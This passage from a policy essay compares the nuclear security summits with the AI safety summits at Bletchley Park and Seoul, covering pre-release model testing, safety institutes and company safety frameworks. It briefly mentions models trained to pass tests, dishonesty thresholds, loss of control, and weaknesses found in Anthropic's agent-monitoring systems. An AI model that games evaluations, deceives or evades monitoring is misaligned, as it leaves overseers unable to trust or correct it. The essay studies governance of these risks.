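Attendance rose from 47 countries in 2010 to 53 in 2012 and 2014, then slipped to 52 in 2016. The Arms Control Association (2012) judged from public documents that governments had completed about 80% of their 2010 pledges by February 2012. The White House (2016) reported that they had completed over three-quarters of the more than 260 pledges from the first three summits. Kutchesfahani and her co-authors counted more than 935 pledges across all four summits, evidently using a broader definition. These completion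 rates are similar to the G7's and have the same weakness, which is that governments could choose promises that were easy to keep.

Tobey writes that 13 countries and Taiwan got rid of their HEU during the summit years, while Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, counts 15 countries. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 11 that did so between April 2010 and April 2016, and three more by August 2017. Four of the 11 (Serbia, Austria, Jamaica and Uzbekistan) did not take part in the summits, so a country could act without sending its leader. The summits may still have helped some of them. Barrett (2014), in *Reflections on the Nuclear Industry Summit and the Nuclear Security Summit*, writes that Canada's prime minister, Stephen Harper, promised technical support for the work in Jamaica in 2014.

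Supporters sometimes overstate what the summits achieved. Kutchesfahani and her co-authors credit the pledges with speeding up a fall in the number of countries holding weapons-usable material, from more than 50 to 22. But on their own list, only 14 countries gave up their HEU after the summits began, so about half the fall must have come earlier. The industry's press release, *Joint Industry Statement Delivered to Nuclear Security Summit* (PR Newswire, 2016), goes further and credits the first three summits with clearing 29 countries of such material. That figure probably includes the earlier removals.

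American efforts to secure nuclear material began in 1991, when Congress funded work in the collapsing Soviet Union. At a bilateral meeting in 2005, five years before the first summit, Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up security improvements at Russian sites and set a 2008 deadline for finishing them. Tobey helped run these programmes from 2006 to 2009 and may be inclined to give them credit, but the figures in his study show how much they had done.

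| Measure | Before the summits | During the summits |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-usable material moved to secure storage in the United States or Russia | Nearly 2 tonnes by the end of 2008 | More than 3 tonnes |
| Storage sites with better physical security | 148 sites in Russia | 32 buildings |
| Border crossings with new radiation detectors | 160 in Russia with American help, and a similar number at Russia's expense | 328 |
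| Research reactors converted from HEU | 18 in the five years before 2009 | 9 from 2009 to 2014 |

The summits probably sped up removals of nuclear material. Reactor conversions did not speed up, although more reactors closed and some of the remaining ones were technically difficult to convert.

The summits' clearest effect was on the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which originally covered civilian material only while it was moving between countries. In 2005 its members agreed to an amendment that also covers material in storage and use, and the facilities that hold it, but few governments ratified it in the next four years. Ratifications rose about fivefold between 2009 and 2016. They reached the required number just before the last summit, and the amendment entered into force that May.

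Some of those governments would have ratified it eventually, but the change of pace is striking. Even the United States had not passed the necessary legislation when the 2014 summit ended, according to *NSS 2014* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that promoted the summits. Matthew Bunn of Harvard, whose work with Anthony Wier was the source of Obama's four-year goal, objects that the amendment requires countries to make rules for nuclear security but doesn't specify what the rules should require. It also has no system of inspection.

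### Armies, outsiders and Russia

Military programmes held about 83% of the world's 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of plutonium. The first communiqué acknowledged that governments must secure material in weapons too, but the pledges dealt mainly with civilian stocks, as does the amended treaty. The three tonnes removed were about 1% of the civilian material and a much smaller share of the total. Tonnage understates the benefit, because a few dozen kilograms from one badly guarded institute might be enough for a bomb. Still, governments were more willing to discuss civilian material, which mattered less to their power than military stocks did. AI summits could have a similar gap if they cover commercial models but leave out military ones.

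About 140 countries were not invited. Iran, one of them, held its own disarmament conference a few days after the first summit. Holgate defended the short guest list as necessary for a useful discussion, but later listed resentment of its "exclusivity" among the reasons many of the hopes for the summits went unfulfilled. According to her 2026 article, some non-aligned countries regard nuclear security as a favour they do for the West.

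Russia, the largest holder of nuclear material, attended the first three summits and boycotted the fourth. Its foreign ministry complained that the organisers suppressed dissent and interfered in the work of bodies such as the IAEA, and that the political agenda "has been exhausted". Relations had already collapsed over Crimea, eastern Ukraine and Syria. Obama's popularity had drawn leaders to the 2010 summit, but Tobey adds that the summits had become so closely identified with him that his difficult relationship with Putin may have kept Russia away in 2016.

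### After the leaders stopped meeting

The leaders were tired of the summits by 2016. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, who had attended all four with four different Belgian leaders, compared the mood to tourism, in that the leaders had seen it and done it. The last summit divided the remaining work among five international bodies, including the IAEA and Interpol, and 40 countries set up a contact group so that the sherpas could keep meeting.

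The IAEA's ministerial conference in December 2016 was an early test of whether ministers could take over from leaders. Despite months of American diplomacy, most governments did not bring specific pledges like those leaders had brought to the summits. In her essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues, Holgate wrote that the familiar arguments over money, military material and disarmament came mostly from countries that had been active in the summits. She did not think the main problem was the IAEA's size, though it has more than three times as many members as the summits had. The contrast with the summits is the best evidence that the leaders themselves had made a difference, because the subject and most of the active countries were the same, and only months had passed. By 2018 she thought officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made".

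The contact group struggled to attract senior officials and became dormant during the pandemic. In 2024 the ministerial conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. Only two countries have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016, according to Neakrase. NTI publishes an index that scores countries on nuclear security. In *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index*, Holgate (2020) linked a sharp slowdown in improvement to the end of the summits. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* (2023) reported the first fall in the median score of countries that hold weapons-usable material.

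The end of the summits does not explain all of this. In January 2016, with one summit still to come, NTI found no improvement in security measures since 2014, according to *Global Nuclear Security Progress Stalled* (Tabirian, 2016). Weeks before that summit, Obama asked Congress for 24% less money for nuclear security cooperation than the year before. The easiest removals were also finished. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, regards the later "phase of regression" as partly natural, because other dangers drew leaders' attention and earlier work had achieved so much.

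Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did further damage, leading to a pause in a joint American and Russian initiative against nuclear terrorism that had 89 member countries. Its replacement has 63 and does not include Russia, China or India, according to NTI (2026). In September 2026 NTI reported a dramatic deterioration in both Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. The American decline was mainly due to the nuclear regulator's loss of independence, a domestic change that has little to do with summits.

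The most durable results needed no further political attention. Ukraine's uranium had left the country before the war, and the amended treaty is still in force, although 47 countries have yet to ratify the amendment. The treaty's members agreed on a detailed plan for future work soon after the 2022 invasion and will meet again in 2027.

### The industry's own summit

Companies own many large nuclear facilities and much of the world's nuclear and radioactive material, so governments needed their cooperation. But industry executives and national leaders met separately. The Netherlands arranged a meeting of executives in Amsterdam in March 2014, around the time the leaders met in The Hague. In 2016 more than 350 people from the industry gathered in Washington, and three of them presented a joint statement to the leaders' summit.

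The industry meetings dealt with details that leaders had little reason to discuss. In Amsterdam, three working groups covered company governance, cybersecurity, and how to reduce the use of HEU and protect strong radioactive sources. Participants promised to name the people accountable for security, make sure they were competent, and test security precautions regularly. Barrett, who attended as president of the Canadian Nuclear Association, found that the leaders mostly called on industry to help, while the industry summit identified more specific measures.

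The two groups met separately but worked on the same things. The 35 governments that made the joint pledge in 2014 also promised to ensure that their security staff were competent, and a new academy opened that year to train and certify such staff. Harper announced Canadian funding for training courses that the power company Bruce Power was developing with the academy's parent body.

It is harder to tell whether companies kept their promises, because the progress reports at each summit came from governments. Tobey could say only that the industry's commitments would strengthen security if companies implemented them. At the 2014 meeting, Ken Ellis, who ran the World Association of Nuclear Operators, urged companies to take the initiative rather than just react to regulation.

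The separation probably did little harm, because governments already had power over these companies. A nuclear operator needs a licence, and a regulator can impose new security rules or shut a plant, so a president could promise better protection without the operator's chief present. Most governments have no comparable control over AI developers, and they know less about frontier models than about reactors. Britain therefore invited company chiefs to the Bletchley Park summit itself.

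## Bletchley Park, 2023

The summit at Bletchley Park grew out of a meeting on 24 May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, received the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they talked politely about the economy until Sunak surprised his guests by raising the dangers of AI. All three agreed to let British officials test new models before release. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentioned risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

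TIME's sources recalled Sunak asking why the three had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about the statement early, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The signatories declared in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the three chiefs, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and executives from Microsoft and Google, but none of Meta's leaders. The statement gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about these could still sign it.

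In early June Sunak and President Biden agreed that Britain would host a summit that autumn, the New Statesman reported.

### What Britain wanted

In September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. It wanted a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international cooperation, measures for companies to take, joint research on testing and standards, and a display of what safe AI could do for the public. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) narrowed the risks to two: misuse, such as using an AI model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. The government left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other bodies already working on them.

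Sunak (2023) gave his reasons in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the summit. Only the developers were testing their models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". But he refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. He thought it unlikely that humanity would completely lose control of AI and told people not to lose sleep over it. He also wanted to attract jobs and investment to Britain, which he expected a reputation for safe AI to do.

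Sunak's most disputed decision was to invite China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak replied to critics that no strategy could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

### The first day

About 150 people came on 1 November, 50% more than the government had planned for. They spent much of the day in eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each group's conclusions, but Britain published these summaries as host, and they are not texts that the participants agreed on.

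| Subject | Chair | A main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | The latest models made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people, and the risk would grow |
| Unexpected advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its developer has released it openly |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Existing models posed no existential risk, but the evidence could not rule one out for future models |
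| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Existing models already threatened democracy, human rights and equality |
| Developers' duties | Michelle Donelan, British technology secretary | Companies had months, not years, to improve their safety policies, and governments still had to regulate |
| National policy | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Good regulation could encourage innovation |
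| International action | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Governments should coordinate their safety research and testing within a year |
| Science | Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser | Sellers of AI should bear the burden of proving that it is safe |

The group on loss of control suggested the strictest measures. It thought governments might need tighter restrictions on frontier AI, or "potentially even a pause" in parts of its development, while safety research caught up. It added that this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from evading the rules.

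The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several proposals from participants. Some wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, or should test models early in training. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

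### A smaller room on the second day

On 2 November ministers held roundtables on election disinformation and future cooperation, while Sunak chaired a session for a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in Sunak's session as ten national governments, the European Union, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

China was not on the list. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) noted that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, had appeared on the same stage as Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, on the first day. He was missing from the group photograph on the second day, and Britain would not explain why, but his ministry then announced that he had attended (Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*). Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that some sessions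 were for "like-minded countries". Wu was also junior to the others present, so protocol may partly explain his absence from the photograph. China did not back the testing agreement reached on the second day, and the ministry declined to say why.

### What the declaration says about catastrophe

All 28 countries represented at Bletchley, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand added its name in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mentions catastrophe in one sentence, which says there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from AI models' most significant capabilities. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse.

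In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing safety policies in each country, which could differ according to "national circumstances". They assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The governments did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or describe a model that would be too dangerous to release, and they did not promise to license, inspect or stop anything. The declaration leaves out military AI and the words "extinction" and "existential", and it mentions loss of control only as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

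The Bletchley Declaration contained little, but it was more than many people expected the United States and China to agree to together. Sunak called it the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks. The United States has not withdrawn its endorsement, despite Trump's scepticism.

### Testing models before release

On 2 November the British government described the testing agreement in three ways, each firmer than the last. In the signed-off statement, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". No company promised to give a particular model to a particular body. In the chair's summary, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement"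 to test new models before their release, which suggested a much stronger commitment than the companies had made in writing.

British officials had already learned that they could demand little from the companies. After the Downing Street meeting, they asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for it too. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

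The officials settled for testing models on the companies' own computers. A company that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs. The officials also kept classified information out of their questions. They could ask, for example, about a harmless virus that required the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one.

In the spring of 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given Britain a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected that companies could not jump through hoops in every country. Britain's AI Security Institute answered in its *Fourth progress report* that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the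 leading companies. That model could have been Google's, so the answer did not contradict Politico.

Access then improved. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By mid-2026 the total was over 30, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. These fixes are the best evidence that something agreed around Bletchley made a model safer.

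Even so, the public could not always tell whether a model had been tested. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers complained that Google would not say whether the institute had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google then confirmed that the institute had tested it (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

The arrangement nearly broke down in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might stop sending new models to Britain, and that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit one. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. The administration had dropped this request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

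Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute still has no legal power to make companies share models. Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful developers before it won the 2024 election, but three years after Bletchley the institute's access still depended on the companies' goodwill. A foreign government could therefore interrupt that access by asking the companies to withhold their models.

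### The institutes and their new names

Britain's institute began as a task force that Sunak's government set up in the spring of 2023 with £100 million. Sunak announced that it would become an institute a week before the summit, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute on the summit's first day. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the think tank CSIS, lists the two institutes among the summit's main tangible results. The American institute is better evidence that a summit can make a government act sooner, because the British task force already existed. But Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before Harris's announcement, so the summit was not Washington's only reason to act.

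At its launch, the British institute's remit covered risks from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. It still researches loss of control. It reports £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff.

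The American institute started with about a tenth of the British budget. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in keeping with the administration's preference for competitiveness over safety rules, but it continued testing models. In 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first judged it too dangerous to release. That May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). The Next Web noted that these arrangements are voluntary and that the centre cannot block a release.

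Other governments copied the idea. An international network of institutes had ten members by November 2024, including Kenya and the European Union. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China, among others, have set up institutes since.

None of these bodies can certify that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every danger, and that some experiments were possible only inside the companies. A clean result means only that, given the access and time they had, the testers did not find a problem.

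### The scientific report

Sunak modelled the report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support the report and nominate advisers, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, according to the UK government's *State of the Science Report* (2023). An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, each shortly before a summit.

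Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line. Bengio's writers take advice from government nominees but control their own text, which lets them work faster and makes them harder for any one government to silence. It also means that no government has formally accepted their findings.

The report has changed less than anything else that came out of Bletchley. It has kept its chairman and its purpose through changes of government in London and Washington. Its weakness is that it is too slow to keep up with events, and the 2026 edition's judgement on loss of control was out of date within months.

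### Did the company chiefs shape the agenda?

On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. The signatories complained that the summit focused on dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The Open Markets Institute's *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth* also accused him of preferring the views of big technology companies. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, called the summit "safety washing" and cited reports that policy fellows had pushed the frontier agenda inside the British and American governments.

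The agenda suited the companies. Three of their chiefs had signed a warning about extinction in May, and by November governments were discussing loss of control rather than copyright, working conditions or monopoly. But many people with no commercial interest in AI had signed the same warning, and in TIME's account it was Sunak who brought up the risks in Downing Street. The companies are also unlikely to have welcomed all the results, since participants in the roundtables expressed support for regulation, a burden of proof on developers and a possible pause.

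None of these ideas appeared in the texts that companies joined. Those texts let the companies keep their model weights and set no penalty for withholding a model. The objection is therefore stronger about what companies had to do than about which dangers governments discussed. The companies could get these terms without writing the agenda because Britain wanted their investment and access that it had no power to demand.

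### Present harms and distant ones

The letter's signatories also argued that people were already losing jobs because of algorithmic decisions, being refused loans because of their postcode, and living under discredited predictive policing. They wanted governments to address these problems before, or at least alongside, remote "existential risks".

The government replied that other bodies were better suited to this work, including the Council of Europe and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This reply has held up fairly well, since the Bletchley summit did not stop later measures elsewhere. The EU's AI Act, which covers hiring and credit decisions, came into force in August 2024, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature the next month.

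The summit also addressed present harms. One of the eight roundtables on the first day dealt with them, and ministers discussed faked election material on the second. The declaration's signatories called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" but limited their agenda for action to frontier risks. The history of the British institute supports the critics' case better. It launched with a promise to study bias and misinformation, but bias was dropped from its remit fifteen months later.

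The word "remote" no longer suits misuse, which was half of the agenda from the start. By 2025, testers were finding weaknesses that could help people make biological weapons. The risk of extinction remains as disputed as it was in 2023.

### Who was shut out

Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said they kept the guest list short because the venue was small and they wanted a focused discussion (UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023)). The government also held four events beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society, and took questions from the public on social media.

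The UK government's final list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 40 companies and related bodies, slightly more than 40 academic and civil society organisations, 27 foreign governments and seven international organisations. Two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, had places, as did the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. But most of the academic and civil society places went to universities, research institutes and think tanks. The list included no trade union, although several million British workers belong to unions and the letter's main complaint was about work. The signatories' phrase, "selective and limited", is accurate. Half of the companies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

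About 165 members of the United Nations did not attend. Three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American governments did. Ministers answered that the countries behind the declaration held most of the world's people and economic output, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). That is true, since those countries include China, India, Indonesia and the United States, but it is little comfort to a small country that will use AI models without a say in how companies test them. China's delegation also asked for more representation of developing countries (Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*). Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects, mainly in Africa, which was useful but did not give African governments a say in testing.

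The second-day session is harder to defend than the guest list. Its ten companies came from only the United States, Britain and France. If a government had needed a leading developer in its country to take part, Australia, Italy and Singapore would have been excluded and China would have had a strong claim to sign. Britain instead chose like-minded governments, which made agreement easier. But a testing agreement that China has not joined gives no assurance to an American developer that fears a Chinese rival.

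## Seoul, 2024: safety commitments by companies

On 21 May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and its American rivals. They promised to publish rules for handling their most dangerous models before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can check whether a company has published its rules, so the commitments are the clearest test yet of whether a summit can change what companies do.

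### Who signed

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments and the original list of signatories. Nine signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics were South Korean, Cohere was Canadian and Mistral AI was French. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were from Abu Dhabi.

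Britain later added Nvidia, Magic (an American coding start-up) and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, to the list of companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

The list of companies that signed the commitments was more international than the leaders' declaration. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration, but China's did not. Two of China's strongest developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the companies' commitments, though.

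### What the companies promised

The commitments describe a sequence of steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of each frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explains how it chose them.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one.
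4. If no safeguard can keep the risk below a threshold, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It publishes all of this as a safety framework before the Paris summit.

For example, a company might decide that no model should be able to guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the company would train it to refuse, filter its answers and test it again. If the testers still got the instructions, the company would have to hold the model back.

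The fourth step is strict for a voluntary text, but each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether they have passed. Governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate", and nobody is assigned to check the results. In Seoul, governments did set a goal of working with companies and academics to develop proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies were still setting their own thresholds in 2026.

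The introduction to the commitments also allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to change as the science develops, provided that the companies explain the changes publicly. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop an uncontrollably dangerous model, so a company can argue that it may drop even this promise if it gives its reasons.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

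By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight.

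Inflection had a partial excuse, since Microsoft had hired away most of its staff two months before the summit. Mistral and Zhipu have continued to release models, but neither had published a framework by June 2026. None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework on METR's list. Their signatures made the commitments look global but gave little reassurance to American developers worried about Chinese rivals.

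### How specific the frameworks are

The Seoul text requires companies to set thresholds for dangerous abilities, conditions for withholding a model from release, and conditions for halting its development, but some published frameworks lack one or more of these. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all 12 frameworks and finds thresholds in nine, conditions for withholding release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

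OpenAI's thresholds are among the clearer ones. It rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A High model needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model, which could create a new kind of threat, also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rules require it to halt development until it has specified them. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

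Some of the companies' limits are lenient, even when stated as numbers. One of xAI's conditions for deployment is that a model be dishonest in fewer than half the cases of a test called MASK. Meta stops development only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic attack possible, so it might continue developing a model that is no more dangerous than a competitor's.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Marks for each criterion ranged from 0% if the company had not mentioned the subject to 100% if it had covered it in exemplary detail. The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best available clause on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the low scores. Every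 company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not whether the rules are wise or the companies follow them. A company with careful staff and a thin document would score badly. The scorers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. The scorers disclose their organization's role and publish the reasons for every score.

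The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a second assessment, covers companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a company survey. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The institute is not a neutral judge, since it organised the 2023 call for a pause, but both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. The table combines the 2025 scores with the institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks, one of the index's six subjects.

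| Signatory | Published a framework | Score for the document, 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | Yes | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
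| Magic | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| IBM, Samsung | In part | Not scored | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI | No | Not scored | D− |
| Mistral AI | No | Not scored | F |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | Not scored | Not graded |

Zhipu avoided an F without publishing anything mainly because it operates under Chinese regulation, according to the institute.

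### An earlier set of promises

Seven companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, followed by eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The commitments covered eight subjects, including testing by outsiders, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. The Seoul text repeats all eight as current good practice.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The evidence was what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies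 scored zero.

That result is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers counted silence as a failure, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Several signatories also do not mainly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But the commitments were still flawed, because the White House set up no way to monitor them. More than two years later, outsiders could not tell which promises the companies had kept.

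OpenAI's 83% here and its 33% from SaferAI measure different things. Wang and her colleagues asked whether companies had done what they promised, and many of the promises were easy to keep. The SaferAI researchers compared the promises themselves with what other dangerous industries do.

### Rewriting the rules

Companies can keep to their safety frameworks most easily while their models are well below the thresholds. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific limits on dangerous abilities. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August, omitted those limits. It also changed several firm promises to things xAI "may" do, including letting outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a report of its test results, although it had committed to share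 them.

Google DeepMind made its rules vaguer too. One threshold in the second version of its framework covered models that greatly speed up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The third version compares the pace only with "historical rates". It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. If every developer reasoned this way, each could justify a slightly more dangerous model by pointing to the last one. But the company also extended the framework to cover manipulation and models that pursue unintended goals.

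Anthropic made the most discussed change. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some of them concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

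Anthropic explained its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also gave outsiders more to examine by providing for external reviews and published reports on the risks of the company's models. In March 2026 METR published a review of one such report. It also published the results of a three-week test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, in which a METR staff member found several new weaknesses. This is better evidence about Anthropic's safety than a promise, but outside reviewers cannot make the company stop.

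The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Under the Seoul commitments, each company was to hold back regardless of what its competitors did, but some now make restraint depend on what the others do. In September 2026 the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

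### Would the companies have written these policies anyway?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published detailed policies before Seoul. METR had proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one that September, before any summit. These three were among the companies closest to building dangerous models, so the Seoul summit added least at the companies that posed the most risk. The Bletchley summit may have contributed a little to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, because Britain had asked developers to publish their safety practices for it.

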